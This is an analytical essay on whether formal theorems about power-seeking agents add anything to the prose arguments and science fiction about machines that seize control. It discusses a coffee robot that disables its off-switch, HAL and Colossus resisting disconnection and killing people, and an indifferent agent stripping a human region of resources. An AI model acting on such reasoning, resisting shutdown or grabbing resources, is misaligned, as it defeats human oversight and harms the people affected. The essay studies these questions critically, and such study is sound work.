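# What formal power-seeking results add to fictional accounts of ambitious machines

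## The question and the terms it needs

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as survival or resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a way of reaching something else. In AI safety, the thesis supports the worry that a capable system with a harmless-looking task might resist shutdown or gather control over people simply because doing so helps with the task. Since 2016, researchers have proved a series of theorems meant to make the thesis precise.

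Novels and films about machines that seize control are much older than the theorems. They encourage readers and viewers to expect that a capable machine will want control, an expectation we can call the narrative intuition. This raises the question of whether the theorems add anything to the case for AI risk that fiction could not, or only restate an old intuition in symbols. The theorems also need to be compared with the informal arguments for instrumental convergence that philosophers and computer scientists made before there were any proofs.

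### Drives, reasons and the charge of anthropomorphism

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote an early and widely read version of the prose argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources. He defined a drive as a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. That definition involves no psychology, but Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, describes a carelessly designed chess robot that resists shutdown, breaks into other machines to copy itself, steals resources and generally behaves "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

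The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but wrote of instrumental reasons instead of drives, because "drive" suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel and sometimes resist. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one serves almost everybody's goals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the argument to a wider public, notably in a 2019 book. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that neither Omohundro nor Bostrom made much explicit use of the concept of power. Later writers adopted "power" as an umbrella term because survival, resources and information all increase what an agent can do.

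Critics replied that all this projects human drives onto machines. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador make the fullest case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it supplies no goal of its own. Animals have a survival instinct because they evolved by natural selection. AI systems did not, so LeCun and Zador argue that they can be intelligent without a drive to survive. Even among animals, they add, intelligence and dominance are only loosely linked. Orangutans are clever and largely solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador argue that people see a necessary connection because they descend from primates for whom intelligence was a route to social rank. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues,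 2019) cites them, along with the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, for the view that the concern comes from anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into things that lack them.

The evolutionary argument is a strong objection to the narrative intuition, but it mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom, who had already made the same point. He opens his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism and argues there that an artificial mind need not care at all about food, reputation or its own survival. Both sides agree that a machine will not simply inherit an urge to dominate. They disagree about whether a machine without that urge might still act much as if it had one. The evolutionary argument doesn't settle this, because it rules out only one source of self-preservation.

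### The informal argument, step by step

Bostrom's argument, with its assumptions written out, goes roughly like this:

1. An agent has a final goal that concerns the world and reaches some way into the future.
2. It can foresee, well enough, where its actions lead, and it picks the ones that serve the goal best.
3. For a great many final goals, success becomes more likely if the agent is still running later, still has the same goal, reasons better and commands more resources.
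4. An agent with any of those goals therefore has a reason to secure these things, even if it sets no value on them for themselves.
5. So many capable agents will probably try to secure them.

Bostrom writes that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The philosopher David Thorstad later attacked the move from step 4 (a thing is useful) to step 5 (an agent pursues it).

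The five steps do not include catastrophe, and Tarsney notes that the argument needs two more premises to reach it. The first is that developers cannot be very confident, before they deploy a new agent, that they have trained the tendency out of it. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities would put humanity in grave danger if it valued power as a means.

Most of the discussion uses two examples. The first comes from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and later authors know it through the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig. Minsky imagined a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in number theory. More computing power would speed up the search for a proof, and the Earth is made of matter that could be turned into computers, so the machine converts the planet and everyone on it. The goal is purely mathematical, and the harm comes entirely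 from step 3.

Russell uses a coffee-fetching robot to make the same point about shutdown. One of his lecture slides presents the argument as a syllogism: the robot must fetch the coffee, it can't do so if it's dead, and so it must disable its off-switch. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, had already argued this way about chess, using one conditional sentence for each drive, and reported that his nine-year-old nephew followed it easily. He also conceded that the reasoning fails for some goals, such as turning oneself off, but called such goals perverse and irrelevant to most real systems.

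In September 2019 the two camps argued in the comments under LeCun's Facebook post about his article, a thread preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a toy world in which an agent earns reward only for fetching coffee, a human has a small chance of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" and stressed that he had not given the agent any hatred or survival instinct. Zador questioned whether this was the best plan. He argued that a robot that attacks people risks retaliation, and that a robot too strong to fear retaliation could protect its switch in countless other ways, such as with a force field. He compared killing the human to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is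 a valid solution but a strange one to expect. Russell answered that he had only described what is optimal in the world as he defined it, and that a robot nobody can switch off should also be avoided.

LeCun's first reply was that the robot's interest in surviving ends once it has delivered the coffee. Bostrom had considered something close to this in a footnote seven years earlier. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as checking had no important drawback for it and no other action had higher expected utility. Whether a real machine would behave that way depends on how its designers wrote the goal. LeCun also replied that designers would add safeguard terms to the objective and amend it when something went wrong, that a super-intelligent machine would still be open to physical attack, and that a second machine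 built to neutralise the first would win. When he mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks some years before, Russell took it as proof that able people do put wrong objectives into powerful systems. Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher, concluded that the matter "boils down to whether we can handle the value misalignment problem".

By that point the charge of anthropomorphism had dropped out of the argument, leaving a question about engineers and institutions that no theorem about ideal agents can settle. Such theorems can, however, help with the earlier exchange between Russell and Zador. Russell had shown what is optimal for one goal in one toy world. Zador guessed that killing humans would be optimal in hardly any scenario, but he gave no way of counting scenarios. Alexander Turner, who had been trying to prove such results that same summer, complains in his *Review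 of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the debate lacked formal grounding. He says the participants should have fixed an environment and some beliefs about what the agent's objective might be, then debated how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it.

The prose argument falls between fiction and theorem, since it already has a general claim, a mechanism that needs no malice, and a fair number of exceptions. Bostrom says, for instance, that agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they lack efficient technology for gathering resources, and that rivals of similar strength may also affect whether it is worthwhile. A theorem can therefore add rather little to his argument, though it can add a great deal to a film. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) expect their own results in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to look trivial to anyone who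 already finds Omohundro's reasoning obvious. Bostrom's terms for quantity remain imprecise, however, including "a wide range" of goals, "many" agents, and "likely".

### A robot with three states

Most of the theorems use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards. Its basic object is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which models an environment as a set of states, with actions that move the agent between them. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the action.

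A simple example is a coffee robot with three states: Office, Kitchen and Off. In the Office it hands over coffee, and it can then drive to the Kitchen or switch itself off. In the Kitchen it can wait, or return to the Office with a fresh cup. Off is a terminal state, meaning no action leads out of it.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, standing for what the agent is to maximise. Let the Office be worth 1, the Kitchen 0 and Off 0.4, the last for the electricity saved. A policy is a rule giving an action in every state. "Shuttle between Office and Kitchen" is one policy, and "switch off at the first chance" is another. To compare them one needs the discount rate, written γ, a number from 0 to 1 saying how much later reward counts against immediate reward. Reward one step ahead counts γ times its face value, reward two steps ahead γ² times, and so on, so that a run through states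 s₀, s₁, s₂ and onwards is worth

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Starting in the Office, the shuttling robot collects 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ²). The robot that switches off collects 1 and then 0.4 on every later step, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.4γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, shuttling earns about 5.3 and switching off earns 4.6. At γ = 0.5, shuttling earns about 1.33 and switching off earns 1.4. The two totals are equal at γ = 2/3. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward over time, so shuttling is optimal for the patient robot and switching off is optimal for the impatient one, although both have the same reward function.

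We can instead vary the rewards, placing a reward of 1 on a single state and 0 on the other two. If the Office has the reward, the robot should shuttle; if the Kitchen has it, the robot should go there and wait; if Off has it, the robot should switch off. Staying on is therefore optimal for two of the three reward functions. The model contains nothing resembling fear, and the two-to-one count comes from the map alone. Turner and colleagues build their POWER theorems on a far more general count of this kind. Such a count covers possible goals and doesn't measure how often an engineer would choose each one.

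### What a proof could add to a story

A proof could give five things that a story lacks: stated conditions, a claim about most goals, a cause other than human-like ambition, limits with counterexamples, and a testable prediction.

Conditions come first because the rest depends on them. A novelist can leave it vague why the machine's plan works. Russell's toy world has explicit assumptions (pressing the button carries no penalty, the human cannot retaliate, only coffee counts), and Zador essentially refuses to grant them for the real world. That disagreement is more useful than one about whether machines have instincts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give this as a reason to build formal models, since one can find out under which assumptions an agent would trade with others, leave them alone or take what they have. But relying on specific assumptions makes the results less general. Tarsney objects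 that the existing theorems assume a good deal about the agent's goals or its surroundings, and so give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of both.

A story shows one machine with one goal, and an author can always choose a goal that leads to disaster, so a story can't provide evidence about goals in general. A proof can improve on Bostrom's claim about "a wide range" of goals, because a proof requires specifying what the range contains and how to count it. But "most reward functions" in a theorem means most by that theorem's way of counting, and the goals of systems people build may be nothing like an even sample of those functions.

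Turner and colleagues claim to show that the tendency to seek power arises from symmetries in the environment. If they are right, their result answers the charge of anthropomorphism more firmly than Bostrom could, because a set of states and transitions doesn't include a human desire for power. Human assumptions could still enter earlier, when someone decides to model an AI system as an agent that pursues a single fixed goal without error. Critics would do better to challenge that decision than the deduction that follows from it.

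With a proof, one can look for the exact point where a claim stops applying, and a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that is too broad. For the three-state robot, the claim stops applying in at least two cases, when Off carries the highest reward and when γ falls below 2/3. Omohundro and Bostrom both listed exceptions, but only as they thought of them, and a film has no marked point where its moral stops applying.

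A testable prediction is the hardest thing to supply. Bostrom thought we could predict that a superintelligent agent would pursue the convergent means, but not which particular actions it would take to do so. A formal result might go further and imply, for example, that trained agents will prefer an action more often when experimenters make it lead to more options. But the optimal policies of an MDP describe how a flawless agent would act, and Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to connect these to the policies that real systems learn.

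## What stories about ambitious machines already supplied

In five works from 1920 to 1979, machines take control for different reasons. In some, the machine resents people or wants to rule them. In others, it takes control or resists being disconnected because of the task people gave it. Russell's coffee robot disables its off-switch for the same reason. If novelists had already reasoned this way about tasks, the idea did not originate with the theorems.

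A machine values control for its own sake if it would still want control even if it could get everything else it wanted without controlling anyone. Otherwise, it values control only as a means.

### Robots that want to be masters

Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* gave English the word "robot". An island factory makes the robots from artificial flesh and blood and sells them as cheap workers, and governments buy them as soldiers. Radius, a robot with an unusually good brain who looks after a library, has smashed some statues and refuses to work. When Helena, the factory manager's wife, suggests that the managers would put him in charge of other robots, he answers, "I want to be master over people." Radius wants control for its own sake, not to complete a task.

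Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, Radius does not cling to life. He asks to go to the stamping mill, where the factory destroys defective robots, because he would rather die than serve. Yet when Dr. Gall, one of the factory's scientists, tells him that the mill will grind him to powder, Radius trembles and his heart flutters "like a human heart". LeCun and Zador point out that evolution gave machines no survival instinct, but in the play Gall gave the robots one. He confesses that he secretly altered their "irritability", and Helena confesses that she asked him to make them more human, hoping they would then hate people less.

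Čapek's other characters have their own theories. Alquist, the builder, blames the greed of everyone involved. Busman, who keeps the accounts, points out that Gall altered only a few hundred robots, about one in every million. He blames the number of robots, which was bound to make them stronger than people sooner or later. His theory doesn't depend on the robots hating people, but he never explains why stronger robots would want to attack anyone. The argument about instrumental reasons later provided that explanation.

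One passage looks like instrumental reasoning. The robots' manifesto calls man a parasite and orders robots to kill every human but save factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials. It continues: "Then return to work. Work must not be stopped." The robots later spare Alquist because he works with his hands as they do. One could read this as the robots continuing their work and removing humans as an obstacle to it.

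The epilogue makes that reading hard to sustain. A year's work has produced a billion tons of coal and more goods than the robots have room for, and when Alquist asks whom it is all for, Radius answers that they had thought it was for future generations. There will be none, because Helena burned the formula for making robots and the robots killed the scientists who might have worked it out again. Eight million robots have died that year. A planner that cared about survival would have secured the formula before the massacre. When Alquist asks why they destroyed mankind, one robot replies that they had to become the masters, and Radius adds that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human: "Read history." (In the Czech text that part belongs to another robot, whom the English stage version cut.) The charge of anthropomorphism fits *R.U.R.* closely, because Čapek's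 robots rebel after someone makes them more like people.

### Machines with a job to do

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) take control of people without hating them. Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town and offer free service under a Prime Directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They replace the police and the bank tellers, and put Underhill, who sells a simpler make of robot, out of business. Then they forbid anything that might injure a person, and operate on the brains of people who object, to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, designed them after one of his discoveries set off a war that destroyed his planet. He and Underhill try to destroy the humanoids' home world with a beam weapon and fail. The humanoids then operate on Sledge, who afterward remembers nothing of his earlier life and is pleased with his care.

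The humanoids take control because of their instructions, so they fit the test above with Russell's robot, but only loosely. Guarding people from every harm mostly means controlling what they do, so control is close to being part of the goal. If Sledge had told the humanoids to mow lawns, most of the plot would disappear. Instrumental convergence is the more surprising claim that even a lawn-mowing machine would have some reason to gather power. Williamson's story is better evidence for a related worry, that objectives that sound good can go wrong when a machine carries them out fully. The humanoids do defeat an attempt to destroy them, as a lawn-mowing machine might, but this is partly because Sledge built them so that people could not exploit them.

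D. F. Jones came closer to convergence in his novel *Colossus* (1966). The United States of North America gives a computer, Colossus, irreversible control of its nuclear weapons, believing that an unemotional machine will keep the country and the world safer. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Charles Forbin, who designed Colossus, agrees because the request seems to fit the defence mission. When the machines begin to exchange theories too fast for anyone to follow, the two governments cut the link. Colossus fires a missile at the Soviet Union, Guardian fires one at Texas, and both refuse to intercept the missiles until the governments restore the link. The governments give in, but too late to prevent explosions that kill thousands of people.

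From there Colossus acquires most of the means on Bostrom's list. It protects its weapons, detonating a warhead that engineers have tampered with and destroying Los Angeles as a punishment. It improves its own thinking, or at least orders Forbin to build a more advanced computer on the Isle of Wight. It takes over the rest of the world's affairs. The engineers built the two computers for opposite purposes, one to defend each side against the other, yet both ask for the link and threaten cities to keep it. This is a small example of convergence, in which different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps. But Colossus also talks about improving humanity and assures Forbin that people will come to love it, which guarding a country doesn't require. Jones gives his machine both a task and something that looks a lot like ambition, and a reader can't easily separate the two.

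HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), has at least two motives, one in Stanley Kubrick's film and one in the novel Arthur C. Clarke wrote alongside it. In the film, HAL reports a fault in an antenna and appears to be mistaken. Two astronauts, Bowman and Poole, shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips. It kills Poole, cuts off life support to the hibernating crew members and locks Bowman out of the ship, telling him: "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." HAL's reasoning is nearly the same as Russell's syllogism about fetching coffee, and the film came out some fifty years before his exchange with Zador. Marvin Minsky, who imagined the Riemann hypothesis machine, was an adviser on the film.

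In Clarke's novel, by contrast, HAL has a general duty to pass on information accurately and special orders to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. It can't do both while the two men are alive to ask questions. Killing the crew satisfies both instructions because it leaves HAL with nobody to lie to, much as X = 642 and Y = −638 satisfy Zador's X + Y = 4. HAL doesn't need more power to do this, or a general reason to survive. The problem comes from a conflict between two particular orders, which a less secretive mission would have avoided.

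*Manacle Forged Minds*, an article on computers in science fiction, reads the HAL episode as the moment an electronic brain stops being a tool and becomes a subject. Clarke's novel opens with prehuman apes picking up their first tools, which serve purposes outside themselves. On this reading, HAL is the tool that acquires purposes of its own. That is a fair account of what interested Clarke, but the instrumental argument doesn't need HAL to become a subject, because a computer could keep exactly the purposes its makers gave it and still lock Bowman out.

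James P. Hogan's novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) is about testing for this danger. *About A I where a classic SciFi work might offer some ideas*, a reader's essay on the Daily Kos site, recounts the plot in full. A survey crew on the Moon needs some ground reshaped and asks the computer network what resources are available. The network, which has recently received routines that let it teach itself, does the job immediately without being told to, in a way nobody had predicted, and nearly kills people. Raymond Dyer, who helped develop the technology, proposes to find out what else such a system might do by giving one called Spartacus control of a nearly finished space station, with repair drones and the means to upgrade its own hardware. The testers plan to provoke it and then see whether people can still shut it down. According to the publisher's summary in Hogan's *Cyber Rogues*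 (2015), a reissue, they are relying on being able to do that or destroy the station.

Descriptions of Spartacus differ on why it fights. Fantastic Fiction's entry on *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* describes it as "complete with a survival instinct", which would make its resistance a design choice. SFBook's review suggests that intelligence probably brings self-awareness, which leads to a survival instinct and then a wish to remove threats such as humans. Daily Kos says Dyer's team is working on useful "instincts" for computers, but attributes the escalation to people repeatedly blocking Spartacus as it tries to carry out its programmed functions. Spartacus only slowly works out that someone is blocking it.

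These differences matter because LeCun and Zador would accept the first account, in which engineers install a survival instinct, and reject the second, in which the instinct follows from intelligence. They call that inference a mistake about primates. Only the account in which people obstruct a task supports the instrumental argument, and Hogan's novel seems to mix it with a built-in instinct. The accident on the Moon is a cleaner example because the network's only goal is to finish the job, and it has no grudge or instinct. The network doesn't seek power either, so the accident illustrates step 2 of Bostrom's argument (a capable planner picks whatever serves the goal) but not step 3.

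### How much of the argument was already there

By 1979, decades before Omohundro's 2008 paper, popular fiction contained a computer that resists disconnection for the sake of its mission, a pair of rival computers that adopt the same means, and a network that does a harmless job in a dangerous way. None of them needs malice. These stories count in favour of the view that the theorems only formalise an old idea. They also count against critics who treat every story about dangerous machines as a story about machines with human passions, a description that fits *R.U.R.* but mostly doesn't fit HAL in the film.

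How a machine comes to have power gets less attention in the stories than in the formal work. In the stories, people usually hand it over. In *R.U.R.* people give the robots firearms to use against rebelling workmen, and governments later turn them into soldiers. Jones's president is glad to hand over the burden of the nuclear arsenal, and HAL runs the life support from the day the ship leaves. Hogan's testers equip Spartacus on purpose. The humanoids come closest to gathering power by themselves, but they do so by offering a free service that people accept. A machine that already holds the weapons needs only a reason to use them, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom predict that a machine without much power would go and get some.

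### Why the plots are poor evidence

The writer and AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to arguing from such plots at all. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), he complained that people discussing AI bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* almost as if they were historical cases. Few of these people believe the films are true, but they still start from the film and adjust, instead of asking what they have reason to expect. Yudkowsky's deeper point is that a story can't express uncertainty. A forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, but a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details, and each added detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. He also quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity goes extinct without warning, since they would be no fun to watch.

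The histories of these five works support Yudkowsky's point. When Williamson expanded "With Folded Hands" into a novel, John W. Campbell, who edited the magazine that ran both, wanted a different ending, and in the novel people defeat the robots with the help of psychic powers. The Prime Directive is the same in both versions. In an early draft of *2001*, the computer, then called Athena, refuses to let Bowman leave the ship because a directive forbids leaving it unattended, and the antenna he wants to fetch drifts away while he reprograms the machine. In Clarke's 1982 sequel, HAL's designer restarts it and explains that the ship faces destruction, and HAL accepts this so that the crew can escape. So Clarke had HAL kill to deal with its orders in one story and give up its existence for the crew in the next. Both make good scenes, but we can't learn from them how often a computer with a mission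 would resist shutdown.

More stories wouldn't help much, because writers don't choose their machines' goals at random. The three-state coffee robot should switch itself off when only Off carries a reward, which would give a film very little plot. Writers leave out such cases, so even a complete library of robot fiction would overstate how often machines seek control, by an amount nobody could work out from the library.

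Scholars who study stories about AI mostly use them to learn about people. In *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed some 300 works, fictional and non-fictional, and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear. One pair links "dominance", the hope that AI will give its owners power over others, to "uprising", the fear that it will turn on them. Another links the hope for a life free of work to the fear of becoming redundant. They argue that the question of control connects the hope to the fear in each pair. Domin, the manager in *R.U.R.*, has both hopes. He wants to make all mankind an aristocracy living off millions of mechanical slaves, but the slaves rise up, and children stop being born because nobody needs people any more. The pairs describe what writers and readers care about, and writers could have given their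 machines the same behavior even if no such machine were possible.

Some of this research is about the harm stories can do. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, warned in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) that exaggerated hopes and fears, and too many humanoid robots, could mislead public debate and so affect research, funding and regulation. Isabella Hermann argues in *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2023) that it is a mistake to take these machines literally, because science fiction is drama for a human audience and its AI is often a metaphor for something in human society. That seems right for Čapek, who credited his brother Josef with the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour, and who wrote a manifesto that resembles one by striking workers. It is partly right for Williamson too. He said in a 1991 interview that he had set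 out to show a perfect machine proving perfectly destructive. Only much later did he see that the story's feeling came from his early childhood on a remote ranch, where his frightened mother kept him too long in his crib, so the humanoids may be based more on her than on any theory of machines.

### What a single story can still do

The stories can still work as arguments. Philosophers often reason from invented cases, and Minsky's machine that turns the Earth into computers is a very short science fiction story. One coherent case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Williamson shows that a machine can sincerely try to protect us and still be unsafe, which many people would have denied in 1947. His physics is nonsense, but readers don't have to accept it to see that guarding people from all harm rules out letting them climb ladders. Nor does the inference depend on where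 he got the idea or on his mother's fears.

Stories can also make people look for a mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Most people who simply read that conflicting orders can produce dangerous behaviour will agree and then forget it. HAL gives them an example to remember, and an engineer who remembers it might well check a set of instructions for a pair that only a terrible action could satisfy. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to this use, because the engineer isn't estimating how likely the plot is. It does apply once the example starts to feel probable, which is hard to prevent because the vividness that makes the story useful can also make it seem likely.

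In a good thought experiment, a reader can change one detail and work out what would happen, whereas even in a good story the writer decides. Anyone can add a penalty for pressing the button to Russell's toy world, or a human who retaliates, and work out the new best plan. Zador did roughly that. A viewer can't work out whether the film's HAL would have killed the crew if the mission had mattered less, or if Bowman had promised to switch it back on afterwards, because Kubrick and Clarke could have written it either way. Even Hogan, whose novel is about an experiment in which testers vary the provocation, decides for himself how Spartacus responds.

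## Benson-Tilsen and Soares: why indifference is enough for taking resources

HAL and Colossus both turn on people who interfere with them. The first theorem, in the 2016 workshop paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, concerns an agent that nobody has obstructed. People live in a place that contains useful resources, and the agent doesn't care what happens there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, under certain conditions, every optimal plan for such an agent includes taking resources from that place. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, likewise wrote in its announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), that a system merely indifferent to its operators' goals can still have incentives to exploit or compete with them.

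### Regions, resources and cheap lunches

The model divides the world into n regions. At each time step the agent picks one action for every region, and a region's present state and the action taken there fully determine its next state. The agent holds a pool of resources, and what it sends to a region determines which actions it can take there. Each action returns some set of resources, which may be larger or smaller than what the agent sent, and whatever the agent didn't send stays in the pool. Resources can include machines and techniques as well as energy and matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent space travel by making all actions in a distant region useless until the agent has acquired and spent the right equipment.

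The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent scores only the final state of the world and follows whichever feasible plan makes that score highest. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same whatever state the region is in, so a city there scores the same as a heap of ash. It acts in such a region only to raise the scores of other regions.

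A "cheap lunch" is a plan for a single region in which every action returns all the resources the agent put in, and at least one action also returns something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of building solar panels, which uses a lot of energy at first and returns it later. Read strictly, their definition excludes this example unless one time step is long enough for the panels to return that energy, because a cheap lunch can't return less than it uses in any step.

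### The theorem and its proof

The main theorem compares two ways of running the rest of the world. Let u be the highest total the agent can reach in all the regions other than i without any resources from i. Now suppose that:

1. the agent is indifferent to region i;
2. region i offers a cheap lunch;
3. there is a plan for the other regions that leaves free, at each step, whatever the lunch needs;
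4. the surplus from the lunch supplies all the extra resources that this plan requires, in time for each step;
5. the plan scores more than u.

Then every optimal strategy includes at least one action in region i that produces new resources.

The proof is short. Combining the lunch with the plan gives a feasible strategy that scores more than u in the other regions. Any strategy that draws nothing new from region i leaves the other regions with only the resources the agent could have had anyway, so it scores at most u there. The agent is indifferent to region i, so that region adds the same constant to both totals. The strategy that draws nothing new therefore scores less overall and can't be optimal.

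A weaker theorem covers surplus resources the agent has no use for. If a cheap lunch fits alongside some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from region i, though others may not. A third theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. The agent still takes resources if the plan beats u by more than Δ, so full indifference is the case where Δ is zero.

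In their discussion, Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that an agent without preferences about a region will strip it whenever doing so yields net resources. This claim is much stronger than the general theorem, whose conclusion covers only "at least one action."

### A mine under someone's house

Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips in one region, and each paperclip takes one unit of energy. The agent starts with 3 units. People live in a second region, which contains a mine that can run only once. Running the mine takes 3 units and returns 5. The agent can therefore make 5 paperclips if it runs the mine first, but only 3 if it doesn't, so the theorem applies and every optimal plan takes energy from the people's region.

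If the mine is deeper, and takes 3 units but gives back only 2, running it would leave the agent with 2 paperclips instead of 3, so the agent leaves the region alone. Its goals have not changed, and it would mine the region if a better drill made the mine give back more units than it takes.

An agent may also leave the region intact for reasons unrelated to the mine. If it counts any damage there as worse than losing 2 paperclips, it won't run even the profitable mine. An agent that wants only 3 paperclips doesn't need the mine, but it has no reason to avoid it either, since a surplus does the agent no harm. Bostrom's example of 32 paperclips raised this case.

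However, a region isn't necessarily safe when one of the theorem's conditions fails. Suppose the mine permanently uses up all 3 units of energy but produces a machine that can make 10 paperclips without any energy. The agent would still run the mine, even though this isn't a cheap lunch because the agent never gets its energy back. The theorem gives sufficient conditions for taking resources, so working out when an agent would hold off requires a separate argument.

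### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example is a toy world in which each region is a row of m symbols. A 0 or a 1 stands for ordered matter, and an X for matter that has lost its order. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to end with as many 1s as possible, with the number in each region multiplied by that region's weight.

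Here they can prove much more than "at least one action". If the agent gives region h a weight of zero, and the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, it burns every symbol in h or all but one, because two unburned symbols in h would always be enough to gain another 1 elsewhere. The requirement of m zeros ensures that the demand for energy is at least as large as the supply in h. With only two zeros to fix elsewhere, the agent would need to burn only two symbols in h and would have no use for the rest.

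A small example shows what happens when the agent does care about region h. Suppose there are two regions of four symbols each, a factory and h. The factory starts at 0000 and has weight 1. Region h starts at 1010 because the people there prefer that arrangement. The agent starts with no energy.

| Weight on h | Factory ends with | Region h ends as |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | four 1s | XXXX |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | three 1s and an X | 1X1X |
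| Above 1 | one 1 and three Xs | 1111 |

Without touching h, the factory could reach only two 1s, because it would have to burn half of itself to fix the other half. At low weights the agent burns everything in h. At middling weights it keeps the 1s and burns the 0s. At high weights it burns most of the factory to fill h with 1s. The people don't keep 1010 at any weight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also conclude from their general version that the agent doesn't leave region h alone, whatever the weights.

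### What this adds to the stories and the prose

Stories about task-driven machines had already done without malice, but their machines mostly turn on people who get in the way or who are the subject of the orders. The theorem requires neither condition. The paperclip agent would run the mine even if nobody in the region knew the agent existed.

The gain over the informal argument is smaller. Minsky's machine already consumed the Earth without any feelings about it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result about indifferent agents plausible "but not especially novel", and gives the example of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning with little concern for their welfare. He thinks the worry about AI has to cover agents that do care about people, and that for those agents the model only raises an old question about trading one group's interests against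 another's. He also asks who sets the weight on the human region. Presumably the designers do, and they could make it large, which would direct resources towards people.

The last row of the table is a partial answer to him. In that row the weight is large and resources do flow into h, but the agent fills h with something its inhabitants didn't want. A large weight helps them only if the agent also counts what they want. Benson-Tilsen and Soares believe it probably won't, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems don't support this. The example assumes that the agent counts something other than what people want, and how likely that is depends on how engineers build and train real systems.

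The theorem works better against the physicist Frank Tipler's optimistic suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that even if the asteroid belt is a richer source, an agent can use both the asteroids and the Earth, so Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. They doubt that anyone could show this, and cite estimates that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds on the order of 10⁸ joules in living matter. On those figures, everything alive on a plot holds only about as much energy as the plot receives from the sun in ten days, so the land would be more valuable to an agent than the life on it.

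This is a good reply, and one that would be hard to make in a story, but it depends on two assumptions in the model. The first is that the agent still has a use for more resources after it has finished with the asteroids. The second is that it acts in every region at once and has no deadline, so work on Earth never delays work in space. A machine that had to choose where to send its first thousand robots might well start with the asteroids.

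Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, but they prove results only for agents that meet the conditions of their theorems, and they don't estimate how many agents do.

### How much the assumptions already contain

Tarsney, who complains that the existing theorems assume too much, points in this case to a world split into discrete regions, with particular rules for how each region changes and how resources spent at one step generate resources at the next. (He also attributes to the power-seeking theorems as a group an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards. That doesn't fit this paper, whose agent cares only about the final state.)

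His main complaint seems right, and the result depends on some of the assumptions more than others. Because regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, damage in one region doesn't spread to the rest. If burning the forests in one region ruined the harvest in another that the agent cared about, it would have a reason to spare the forests despite being indifferent to them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that real physics has no such boundaries. They also assume that extra resources never do any harm, so having to store and guard them is never a burden. Finally, they assume that the agent always finds the best plan, which requires it to be more or less omniscient, so they admit that the result may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm would find.

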